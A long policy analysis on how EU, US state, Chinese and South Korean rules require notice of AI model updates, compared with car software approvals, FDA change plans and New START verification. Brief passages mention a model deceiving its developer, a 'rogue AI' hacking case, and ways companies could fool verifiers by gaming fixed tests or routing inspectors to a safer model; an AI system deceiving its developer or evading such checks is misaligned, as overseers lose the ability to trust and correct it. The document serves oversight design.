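American and Chinese companies develop most of the models that these rules cover, so the AI Office is already a foreign verifier for them. The EU can demand their reports because the companies want to sell to its 450 million people. Signatories give the AI Office the full text, except where national security laws that apply to them require redactions. A developer's own government could use such a law to keep parts of a report from the AI Office.

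Other countries see much less. Companies publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can leave out details that would weaken safeguards or reveal commercial secrets. Article 78 of the AI Act requires EU authorities to keep the full reports confidential, but lets them share confidential information with regulators in other countries that have signed agreements to protect it. Japan or Canada might reach such an agreement, though a state that the EU regards as a rival probably could not.

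General-purpose models without systemic risk have no Model Report. Under the transparency chapter published by the European Commission (2025), their providers keep technical documentation up to date and give it to the AI Office on request. The office would learn about an update this way only if an official asked for the documentation routinely or because they suspected that the model had changed.

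The Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since August 2, 2026. It can now request information, obtain access to models and order recalls (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Under the Act, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, who may use the API or ask for deeper access, including to source code. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access.

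These powers partly make up for the limits of outside measurements. If a test of logprobs or refusals showed that a model had changed and the AI Office had no matching report, the Office could require the provider to explain. By contrast, Lambda and Nebius were free to turn down a similar request from researchers. The provider could still answer that the change was immaterial, but it would be answering officials who could test the model.

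### California's test of substantial modification

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and applies to "frontier developers," companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), such a company must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model."

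The compute threshold includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so an update can bring a model under the law. If a company trained a model with 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations and later used another 8 × 10²⁴ for reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.03 × 10²⁶. The model would then count as a frontier model, even if its name and size had not changed.

SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified." Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must explain in a published safety framework how they decide when a modification is large enough to need a new report. A company that later makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new text with a justification. It could therefore narrow its definition, release an update that the old definition would have covered, and explain the change weeks later. That would attract criticism, and the attorney general might examine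 whether the company had followed its own framework, but the law sets no minimum for the definition.

Under SB 53, a smaller frontier developer doesn't need a framework, so it doesn't have to explain which changes it considers substantial. The law's civil penalties also apply only to large developers. A company with a frontier model and revenue of $400 million would be legally required to report but would face no fine under SB 53 for failing to do so.

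Every transparency report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A developer can put all this in a system card, the safety report that many already publish with a model.

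The list does not include an API name, a snapshot identifier or a hash, so a company could comply fully and outsiders might still be unable to tell which snapshot its results describe. OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5 left them unable to tell. An analysis by the California State Assembly notes that the law sets no specific standards for the disclosures. Companies may also redact trade secrets and information that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security, provided they describe the redaction where they safely can and keep the full text for five years.

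The reports California requires are public, so an inspector in Beijing or Brussels can read one as soon as a Californian can, without an agreement between governments. But a company can publish its report at the moment it releases the model, which leaves inspectors no time to test the model before release.

The reports also cover only deployed models. Making a model available to outsiders mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count as deployment, so preview builds for testers can fall outside the reporting requirement. For models used inside the company, large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic-risk assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. These summaries are exempt from public records requests.

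California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. That is about 0.2% of annual revenue for even the smallest company the law covers. Under the EU AI Act, a company with €10 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to €300 million. Bad publicity may deter large companies more than California's fine does.

### The New York and Illinois laws

New York's original RAISE Act, passed in 2025, did not require a transparency report. The state added that requirement when it rewrote the law on California's model, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) has the same trigger for the report as California's law and requires the same contents. Like California's law, it also requires large developers to explain what they count as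 a substantial change. The fine is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

The new law also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with an office in the state's financial regulator. They must renew it every two years, or sooner if the filed information changes materially. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so it does not serve as notice of a model update. The office will publish a list of the developers who have filed, but not a list of their models.

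The office's power to make rules may be more useful, because the office can consider additional reporting or publication requirements if they would improve safety and transparency. That power seems broad enough to cover snapshot identifiers. The office can also share incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments with "other governmental entities." The law doesn't define that phrase or expressly limit it to American entities, but the office has full discretion and may consider national security before sharing anything.

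New York's duties fall on developers. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), companies that only host, license or build on other companies' models are not frontier developers. This exemption spares thousands of small businesses from writing reports about models they didn't make. It also lets a hosting company change a filter or reduce a model's numerical precision without having to report it. Hosts accounted for most of the unexplained changes that Chauvin and colleagues detected.

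Illinois followed on July 7, 2026, when its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the act requires a report before a developer "substantially" modifies a model but does not define the word. The maximum fines match New York's, and large developers will need third-party audits, which neither California's nor New York's frontier law requires, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

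The Illinois law's duties to publish a framework and undergo audits start in January 2028, a year after the rest of the law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have effectively created a national standard, since developers will offer the same models throughout the country. If so, that standard includes a word that all three states' laws use but leave undefined.

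### Enforcement in California and the prospect of federal law

Enforcement in California has so far focused on incidents. On September 29, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI in an investigation of incidents involving the company's models, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). A month earlier, he had announced a formal investigation into an incident at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. No court appears to have ruled on when a modification is substantial.

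Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover that hacking case. The law's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has materialized, although it also includes some cases in which a model deceives its developer. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, considers the gap a mistake. The hack became public anyway, but an update that made a model somewhat more willing to help with dangerous requests could fall outside a company's definition of "substantial" and go unnoticed.

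*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. The critique expects enforcement to depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Measuring drift could give the attorney general some grounds for suspicion, but it would not show whether a company had applied its own definition honestly.

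In September 2026, California became the third state, after Connecticut and Virginia, to adopt a framework for independent verification of AI. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes the two bills that established it. Verifiers with access to a company's records could check its updates against the reports it published, if their audits cover that question.

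*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government the means to check them. It identifies the level of detail in safety frameworks as one of the early choices that will shape the system for years. That detail matters a great deal for updates, because companies define "substantial" in their frameworks. If a company wrote only that it considers "all relevant factors", an inspector would have nothing to check.

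Congress could override the state laws before anyone settles these questions. President Trump's December 2025 executive order called for a single, "minimally burdensome" national policy and directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, argues that replacing the state laws will take a bipartisan deal.

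Two drafts from 2026 show what such a deal might contain. The Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June, closely follows the three states' requirements for frontier models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thinks it would do more harm than good because it would override state laws so broadly. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a bill that would also override state AI laws and would let the federal government block unsafe models.

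Neither draft had displaced the state laws by November, when Singer and colleagues wrote that the federal government was grappling with questions similar to California's. SB 53 states that it doesn't apply where federal law preempts it. A federal law that required the same public reports would change little for a foreign verifier. But if the reports went privately to an American agency, a verifier from a rival state would lose the only legally required notice it can read today.

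### China's registrations and South Korea's safety duty

China's main rules apply to services for the public in mainland China. Provisions on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, cover companies whose services could influence public opinion or mobilize people. Within ten working days of starting such a service, a company must file its name, field of use, algorithm type and a self-assessment with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The company must amend the filing within ten working days after any of this information changes and cancel it within 20 working days after the service ends. The cancellation is closer to a retirement notice, but the regulator receives it after the service has ended.

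The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply the same filing and amendment rules to chatbots and similar products, and require a safety assessment. The regulator can warn a company that ignores the filing rules and order it to correct the problem. If the company refuses, or the case is serious, the fine under the 2022 provisions is 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (very roughly $1,400 to $14,000). The regulator can also suspend a service, which would cost a large company far more.

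The deadline for amendments applies only when the filed information changes, and new post-training may leave the service's name, purpose and type of algorithm the same. A technical standard comes closer to covering such an update. China's cybersecurity standards committee issued it in 2024 as TC260-003, and a national standard followed in 2025. It calls on providers to repeat their own safety assessment after "important" updates and upgrades to a model, but doesn't define "important."

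Anyone can read the regulator's lists of registered algorithms and generative AI services. They name each service and its provider, which could help a foreign verifier notice a product missing from a company's own list. The lists don't identify model snapshots, and the safety assessments are not public.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on January 22, 2026, requires operators of systems trained with very large amounts of compute to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's lifecycle and to submit the results to the science ministry. This duty continues after release, but modifying a model triggers no separate duty under the Act, and there is no deadline tied to an update. Fines go up to 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government announced that it would wait at least a year before imposing them.

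The table compares the rules as they apply to updates.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Who receives what | Maximum fine | Can a foreign body see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | A change that materially undermines the case for accepting the risks | Assessment and report finished before release; AI Office gets the report within 5 business days of confirmation | AI Office: full safety report. Public: a summary where necessary | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Summary only, unless a confidentiality agreement allows more |
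| California SB 53 | "Substantially modified" model, as the developer defines it | Before or at release | Public: basic facts, and risk summaries from large developers | $1 million per violation | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same as California | Before or at release | Same as California | $1 million, then $3 million | Yes |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027, with some duties from 2028 | "Substantially" modified model, undefined | Before the modification | Public: a report similar to California's | $1 million, then $3 million | Yes |
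| China's filing rules | Change in the filed information | 10 working days after the change | Regulator: amended filing | 100,000 yuan | Public lists only |
| China's technical standard | "Important" update | After the update | The provider keeps its own assessment | None of its own | No |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | None specific to updates | None specific to updates | Ministry: results of risk management | 30 million won | No general right to see it |

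### One update under each law

Suppose an American company trained a model called Heron 2 with 6 × 10²⁶ operations. Customers complain that it refuses harmless questions about biology, so in December 2026 the company runs another round of post-training, which uses 1% of the original compute. The new version answers more harmless questions, but it refuses only 90% of dangerous ones, down from 95%. The company releases it under the existing name, heron-2. The company has signed the EU's Code, earns more than $500 million a year, and also offers a public chatbot in China and South Korea.

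In the EU, Heron 2 remains the same model because the original provider made the change. The company still has to consider whether the update has materially undermined its safety report. The Code gives further post-training as an example of a change that could do this, and the model now answers 10 in 100 dangerous questions instead of 5. If the report relied on refusals to show that the biological risk was acceptable, the company would struggle to argue that the increase is immaterial. It would have to finish a new assessment before the release and send the AI Office the updated report within five business days of confirming it.

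If a separate classifier blocks nearly all dangerous answers, the company might reasonably argue that the lower refusal rate hardly affects the overall risk and that its existing justification still holds. To judge that argument, the AI Office would need to know about the update and probably test the whole system.

Suppose instead that the company had licensed the weights to another firm, which ran the same post-training. The modification would use 1% of the original compute, far below the one-third threshold, so the guidelines' presumption of a new model would not apply. The same change in behavior would probably create a reporting duty for the original developer but not for the other firm.

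In California, whether a company must report the update depends on its framework. If the framework counts a modification as substantial only when a model reaches a higher level of dangerous capability, the company doesn't have to report, because the update added no biological knowledge. If the framework also counts any retraining that noticeably weakens refusals, the company must publish a report by the day of release. Two companies could therefore make identical updates and only one would have to tell the public. The published report would give a release date but might not identify the new weights behind heron-2.

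New York and Illinois would require nothing in December 2026. If the company waited until January, New York would apply the same test as California. In China, the company should repeat its own assessment if it considered the update important, but it would have to amend its filing only if the registered details had changed. South Korea would expect the company to keep managing the risk but would not require a separate notice. A foreign verifier outside the EU might therefore see no notice of the update in any country, even if the company obeyed every law.

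If the company had loosened the classifier without changing the weights, the EU's trigger could still apply, because the justification may depend on that safeguard. SB 53 is less clear. It requires a report on a substantially modified "model," which most developers would probably take to mean the weights. But the law defines an AI model broadly, as a kind of "engineered or machine-based system," so a prosecutor could argue that it includes the classifier. A company that had promised in its framework to use the classifier might also break the law by weakening it, even if it did not have to give notice.

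The laws also differ in how they treat repeated small updates. Suppose the company updated its model five times, and each update lowered the refusal rate by two percentage points, taking it from 95% to 85%. The EU's trigger compares the current model with the justification in the report, so the changes add up. SB 53 requires a report on a substantially modified version of an "existing" model but doesn't specify whether "existing" means the previous snapshot or the last one the company reported on. A company that always compared with the previous snapshot would find five small changes and publish nothing, even though the model would now answer three times as many dangerous requests as the one in its report.

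## How update notice works for cars, medical devices and nuclear arms

AI developers mostly decide which updates to report. Carmakers and medical device makers have less freedom, because a public authority approves their products and can check how they handle changes. The United States and Russia accepted even closer scrutiny, sending each other notices about individual missiles and bombers for twelve years.

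### Cars and their software numbers

In Europe, Japan and many other countries, a manufacturer needs an authority's approval for each type of car before selling it. A software update can change how an approved car steers or brakes. *UN Regulation No 156*, from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, sets rules for such updates and took effect on January 22, 2021. According to SecureWorld, an authority must confirm that the manufacturer has a suitable system for managing updates before it approves a car. In the EU, this requirement has applied to new types of car since July 2022 and to all new cars since July 2024.

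The regulation links software to approvals through an identification number called the RXSWIN. UL, a testing company, gives the example of steering systems, which UN Regulation 79 covers. The number starts with "RX79," and the manufacturer adds its own identifier for a version of the steering software. An inspector can read the number from the car and use it to check the steering's approval status.

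For every update, the manufacturer must work out whether an existing approval still holds. It checks whether the update changes anything the authority relied on when it approved the car, or adds or enables a function the car didn't have then. If an update only rearranges the radio menu, the manufacturer records its assessment and releases the update. If an update changes how strongly the car corrects the driver's steering, the manufacturer probably needs an extended or new approval, and the steering number changes too.

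The number has to change only when the approval does, so several versions of the software can share one number. According to itemis, a software company, the manufacturer must be able to show at any time which versions each number covers. Authorities therefore have few numbers to track and can ask for the details when they need them. But if a manufacturer wrongly decides that an update is irrelevant to the approval, the number stays the same, and an inspector who reads it won't notice the error.

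Carmakers first assess their own updates, as AI developers do under California's SB 53. But for cars, UN regulations specify what a steering system must do and how to test it, so an authority that doubts a manufacturer's assessment can repeat the test.

Under a 1958 UN agreement, countries that apply a vehicle regulation accept each other's approvals. A Japanese authority, for example, can rely on tests supervised in France without sending anyone to the factory. This is the cheapest form of foreign verification described here, but Japan has to trust the French authority. Neither the United States nor China is a party to the agreement.

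Countries also recognize each other's approvals less fully for cars already on the road. An update that one country accepts for its registered cars may need separate permission in another. Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, called for countries to harmonize their registration laws so that manufacturers could send registered cars updates that affect their approval.

Experts are still settling basic details of the system. In April 2026, a UN working group was discussing how to apply the RXSWIN across vehicle regulations (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). A separate proposal, listed on GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, would drop a requirement that manufacturers declare software versions whenever these change, because manufacturers would already declare them under each relevant regulation.

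The best-known case of undeclared car software predates these rules. In 2015, US regulators accused Volkswagen of installing software that recognized an emissions test and fully switched on the pollution controls only during the test. The company had sold about 11 million such diesel cars worldwide. Researchers had exposed the problem by measuring exhaust on the road. An identification number would probably not have helped, because the cars were running the software that Volkswagen intended, and the authorities had approved them without knowing what it did outside the laboratory.

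### Medical devices and changes approved in advance

A manufacturer generally needs permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. For AI software, which developers often improve by retraining, this could mean a new application for every important update. A manufacturer can avoid this by including a *predetermined change control plan* in its application to sell the device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, and the FDA reviews them together with the device.

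FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out three parts of a plan:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes, the performance the manufacturer expects afterward, and whether software or people will carry them out.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It includes pass marks that the manufacturer sets before it has any results.
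- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of the changes and how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

The current edition of the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, issued in August 2025, recommends that each plan contain only a limited number of changes that the manufacturer can test. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a plan doesn't allow a manufacturer to replace the model at will or let it learn without supervision.

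A plan is closer to advance permission than to an update notice, because the manufacturer can make changes that fit the plan without a new application. The manufacturer documents each change in its own quality records, so the FDA knows in advance what may change, but not necessarily when it does. If the manufacturer later applies to make a change the plan doesn't cover, it should give the FDA a summary of past changes. Users should learn about changes from the device's labeling, such as a version history.

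If a manufacturer breaks its plan, the device would generally count as "adulterated and misbranded," which makes it illegal to sell across state lines. The FDA can then have it seized or seek a court order. A manufacturer will usually need a new application to change the plan itself.

Fibresolve, a cloud-based program that helps diagnose a lung disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is an example of how an update works under a plan. The first version, which the FDA authorized in 2024, analyzed only CT scans. The second also uses a patient's age, sex and lung capacity. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease.

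The new version identified 37 of the 83 patients, compared with 34 for the old one, and the two gave the same answer for 290 of the 300. The improvement could easily be due to chance, but the plan required only that the update be no more than ten percentage points worse than the original. The new version also had to meet the same minimum standards as the original, with sensitivity (the share of sick patients it identifies) above 30% and specificity (the share of other patients it correctly clears) above 80%. These fixed minimums prevent small declines from adding up unnoticed, which SB 53 may allow. However, the developers ran this comparison themselves, and if they reused the same patients to test many versions, they could end up choosing updates that happened to suit that group.

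Few manufacturers use such plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined AI devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025. Of the 794 devices, 43 (5.4%) had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). For 74% of the plans, public documents described how users would be notified. Most of these plans relied on changes to the labeling or instructions, and 18%, or about six devices, used release notes.

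Dabek and colleagues see the low uptake as a missed opportunity and suggest that unidentified barriers remain. One barrier may be that manufacturers have to predict their changes. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, which discusses a European proposal to adopt similar plans, points out that makers of innovative AI devices often can't anticipate changes when they apply.

The list of device versions is easy to define partly because manufacturers usually lock an AI model before selling it, so it doesn't keep learning from each patient. FDA inspectors can compare a manufacturer's records with its plan, but they would find it harder to detect a change missing from those records. Hospitals' reports of harm are a weak substitute. *AEGIS* notes that the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture a gradual decline in accuracy, which isn't a reportable event. The uptake figures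 cover only what manufacturers disclosed about their plans, so they can't show how many manufacturers followed those plans.

### Missiles with serial numbers

The New START treaty is the closest precedent for notices to a foreign verifier, because its notices went to a rival government. It took effect on February 5, 2011, and limited the United States and Russia each to 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads attributed to them, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, whether deployed or not.

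Each side gave the other a database of its forces within 45 days and updated the whole of it every six months. Every missile and bomber had a *unique identifier*, much like a serial number. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that identifiers on stored missiles were meant to reduce fears of hidden stocks. Between updates, notices kept the database current. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* describes the rules in detail, and the life of one solid-fuel missile shows how they fit together:

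1. At least 48 hours before the missile leaves the factory, its owner sends a notice with its type, identifier and location. The other side can then point a satellite at the factory.
2. When a crew loads the missile into a silo, the owner has five days to report the change.
3. The missile appears in the next six-monthly database, which also gives the total number of warheads at each missile base.
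4. If inspectors visit the base, the hosts declare how many warheads each missile there carries. The inspectors choose one missile and count.
5. If the owner later fires the missile in a test, it sends another notice and the missile leaves the list.

The treaty also specified when a government had to give notice of a new type of missile. The owner had to announce the arrival of the first prototype at a declared site, then declare a new type after the twentieth test flight or 30 days before deployment. Neither government could avoid this by deciding that its new missile was not "substantially" new. The rules were looser for weapons outside the treaty's definitions. Either government could raise a new kind of weapon in a joint commission, but the owner didn't have to delay deployment while they argued.

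By February 1, 2023, the two countries had exchanged 25,449 notices, about six a day, but had carried out only 328 inspections. *New START Treaty Implementation Update* reports that each side used all 18 of its permitted inspections in 2011. The two governments could evidently handle thousands of notices a year when the notices had a fixed format and went through dedicated offices.

Inspectors could count the warheads on at most ten missiles a year, but even a small random sample can deter large-scale cheating. If a country had put extra warheads on 10% of its missiles, ten random checks would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one. If it had done so on only 1%, the chance would be about 10%.

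Inspections also confirmed that the sites visited held no undeclared items, so they helped both to check what a country had declared and to look for what it had left out, two tasks that Baker and colleagues distinguish. Elsewhere, each side relied on satellites and other intelligence. The treaty prohibited both countries from interfering with the other's satellites or hiding things from them, with some exceptions for normal operations at bases.

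The treaty left some gaps on purpose. Inspectors could not examine test bombers, so the treaty capped them at ten per country. Some laws exempt AI models in testing, but without such a cap. The treaty also barred each government from publishing the other's unique identifiers and site coordinates unless both agreed, so a third country could see the published totals but couldn't check the list.

### What happened when the notices stopped

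The United States and Russia paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, but they continued to exchange notices. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working* put the total at 19,852 notices in 2020, so the two sides exchanged over 5,000 more before Russia withdrew from the process. The United States tried to resume inspections in August 2022, but Russia refused.

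On February 28, 2023, Russia declared that it was suspending the New START treaty and stopped sending the required notices and data. The United States considered the suspension legally invalid but withheld its own database update in March and most of its notices from June 1. The US State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) describes these steps as reversible measures to bring Russia back into compliance. Russia did not return to compliance, and each side was left with less information about the other.

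The United States kept notifying Russia of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement, and Russia said it would do the same. Both sides benefit from sending these notices even when relations are bad, because they reduce the risk that a government mistakes a test for an attack. Each has less to gain from helping the other count its warheads.

The loss of notices and inspections made small violations much harder to rule out. The US State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) states with high confidence that Russia did not engage in large-scale activity above the treaty's limits in 2024. But it says Russia was probably close to the warhead limit and may have slightly exceeded it for part of the year. The department called the missing information "uniquely valuable," but acknowledged that notices, data and inspections would not have removed all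 uncertainty about the exact number of warheads.

New START's verification system worked for years before politics ended it. "New START is suspended because relations are bad," the arms-control researcher Andrey Baklitskiy wrote, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*. By the time the treaty expired on February 5, 2026, some people were already calling it a "zombie" because it had no working verification, the Council on Foreign Relations reported. Its expiry left strategic nuclear weapons without a treaty limit for the first time since 1972, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

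### How far the comparisons hold for hosted models

The table compares the three regimes with the usual practice for hosted AI models.

| | Entry on the list | When the recipient learns of a change | Who can catch an omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Approved type and its software number | Before release, if the change affects the approval | Approval authorities and anyone who tests the car |
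| Medical devices under a plan | Authorized device and its permitted changes | Possible changes in advance; actual changes often later | FDA inspectors, mainly from company records |
| New START | Each missile, launcher and bomber | Usually within five days; 48 hours before some missiles leave the factory | The other government, by satellite and inspection |
| Hosted AI models | Usually an API name | Often on the day, sometimes never | Customers and researchers who compare answers |

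A missile is a large object in one place, and building another takes a factory and a long time. A company can copy a model's weights in hours or less and run them in several countries at once. It can also combine the same weights with different filters and prompts, so counting sets of weights doesn't give the number of systems in use. A hash of the weights is in some ways a better identifier than a missile's serial number, because changing a single weight changes the hash. But an inspector needs access to the weights to compute it, much as a New START inspector had to visit a base to count warheads.

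The treaty's five-day deadline would be too slow for many AI updates. A missile moved into a silo will usually still be there when the notice arrives, but the faulty update that made Grok post antisemitic remarks was active for only 16 hours. A notice sent within five days could have arrived long after xAI fixed the problem. Replacing a hosted model can also remove evidence, because customers have no copy of the old one, whereas investigators can examine a car that still has the suspect software.

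Companies that host their software centrally can still check updates in advance. Fibresolve also runs in the cloud, and its developers kept the first version, tested the second against it and could have withheld the second if it had failed. AI companies could do the same with most planned updates. They would need an exception for urgent repairs, such as OpenAI's change to GPT-4o's system prompt late on a Sunday night.

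Deciding what those checks should measure is harder. A steering system has a defined job, and Fibresolve answers one medical question, but a general-purpose model does thousands of things, so an update can improve its coding and weaken its refusals at the same time. A regulator would have to choose a limited set of dangerous abilities and behaviors to test, and a harmful change outside that set could pass every test.

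The size of the permitted decline would matter as much as the choice of tests. Suppose a plan for the imaginary Heron 2 model used the same ten-point margin as Fibresolve's. With enough test questions, the update that lowered refusals of dangerous requests from 95% to 90% would pass, although it doubled the number of dangerous answers. It would fail under a two-point margin, but the company would then need to send roughly 1,500 dangerous requests to each version to have an 80% chance of clearing an update that changed nothing. A large developer could run that many tests, so the extra testing is a poor reason to accept the wider margin.

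Researchers disagree about how well the medical approach suits AI that changes often. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* calls the FDA's plans the most developed reference point for the EU law's exception for changes defined in advance. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* gives a less favorable assessment, because unanticipated changes still need a new authorization. The doubts probably apply even more strongly to general-purpose models, since medical devices have narrower purposes. A company might be able to specify a monthly round of post-training in advance, but not an ability its staff didn't expect.

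Inspections at short notice, like New START's, are part of the "treaty-grade" assurance that Brundage and colleagues judged infeasible for now. The nuclear comparison suggests that without them, a foreign verifier would be in roughly the same position as the United States after 2022, able to detect large violations by its own means but unsure about small ones. The verifier might be worse off, because satellites can photograph a missile base whether or not its owner cooperates, while an AI company can close the verifier's account or remove the logprobs needed for its tests. A treaty on AI would need an equivalent of New START's ban on interfering with satellites.

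The American and Russian governments controlled their own missiles and could report on them directly. Private companies control most advanced AI models, so a government would first need the power to make them report every relevant update. Even a government that wanted to be honest with a rival could pass on an incomplete list if a company had misled it.

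## Proposals for advance notice and the objections to them

The most detailed proposals for tracking models after release are a set of disclosure triggers designed around EU law and a plan for national model registries. Plans for international agreements focus on computer chips and testing. Neither the declaration governments and companies signed in Paris in November 2026 nor the framework the UN Secretary-General outlined that month includes a duty to announce updates.

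### A different duty for each kind of change

Besides scoring companies' disclosure, Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing vague legal terms such as "material change" with three triggers:

- The capability trigger applies when an update moves a model's benchmark scores past a threshold, significantly changes how it responds to a fixed set of refusal tests, or gives it a dangerous ability it didn't have before. The company must then repeat the full evaluation that the AI Act requires for models with systemic risk.
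- The drift trigger applies when the model's answers to a large set of prompts have shifted past a threshold. A tester could measure this from the overall meaning of the answers or from how reliably the model follows a required format. The company must then update its documentation.
- The component trigger applies when the company changes part of the serving stack, such as a system prompt, classifier, router, tool or limit on computing power per answer. The company must log the change within a fixed period.

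In the Heron 2 example, the update that lowered refusals of dangerous requests from 95% to 90% would set off the capability trigger if the threshold were five points or less. If the company loosened a classifier instead, it would have to log the change even if all test scores stayed the same.

Because the drift trigger is based on measured behavior, it could also catch accidental changes, which a company can't log if it doesn't know about them. In August 2025, for example, bugs made Claude worse, though nobody at Anthropic intended it. The measurements must be sensitive enough to detect such changes, and Anthropic's own evaluations missed those bugs for weeks.

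Abraham and Bucknall call their thresholds illustrative and don't try to settle which behaviors matter or how much drift is too much. They leave open the length of the reporting period and propose no new penalties. Companies could log component changes after making them, so the system isn't primarily one of advance notice. It relies on duties in the AI Act and its Code of Practice, so the EU's AI Office would be the main recipient. The proposal includes no separate notice to other governments.

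A company that knows the prompts in a fixed test could also game it by keeping the model's answers to those prompts stable while the model's other behavior changes. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the tests regularly or giving qualified outsiders private prompts, though they expect this to reduce gaming but not eliminate it.

### Legal protection for outside testers

Of the nine companies in the Scorecard, only Meta, DeepSeek and AI21 have no terms of service that could restrict benchmarking. Cohere, the only one with an explicit ban, earned the highest percentage of its available points. Some hosts have similar rules. Together AI, for example, prohibits "competitive analysis or benchmarking."

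Abraham and Bucknall therefore pair their triggers with a legal safe harbor for people who test models in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, testers might have to explain their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the company within a set period. They cite comparable protections in copyright law, financial regulation and whistleblowing.

A foreign government inspector could probably meet these conditions, but inspectors should be able to notify the company after testing. If they had to identify themselves beforehand, a dishonest company could send their requests to a safer model. The safe harbor would also need to stop companies from closing a tester's account in retaliation, because protection from a lawsuit is of little use to an inspector who can no longer reach the model. A safe harbor in one country's law might not protect an inspector working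 from another, so a treaty would have to extend it to foreign inspectors.

### Registries of models

In *AI Model Registries* (2024), McKernon, Glasser and colleagues propose that national governments keep databases of the most powerful models. A developer would have to register a model before giving the public access to it. The registry could, for example, cover models that are trained with at least 10²⁶ operations or on at least 10¹⁴ tokens, or that use at least 10¹² parameters (individual weights) at a time. For models that specialize in dangerous areas, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, the compute threshold would be a thousand times lower.

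McKernon and colleagues would let developers register similar models as a family, because a full entry for every version would be a lot of work for both companies and officials. OpenAI's GPT-3, for example, began as a family of eight models and had grown to at least fifty by 2024. A new version would need a full entry if it exceeded every earlier model in the family by a set margin, such as 20%, in size, training compute, training data or a measured dangerous ability. It would also need one if it was released long after the family was first registered, though the proposal gives this limit as three years in one place and two in another. For other updates, the developer would report only the new version's name.

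Such a registry would do well on completeness, because even minor new versions would be listed before release. But the entries might reveal little. Heron 2's update added only 1% to its training compute and left its size unchanged, so the developer would have to report the new name but not the lower refusal rate. Loosening a classifier wouldn't create a new version, so it wouldn't require a new entry.

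Developers would also have to review their entries twice a year, which could reveal some changes to the system around the model. McKernon and colleagues rejected the quarterly reviews that the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024 because they expected these to add paperwork but little safety information. They thought yearly reviews would leave entries out of date. Even with two reviews a year, a company could loosen a filter in February and restore it in April without the change appearing in the registry.

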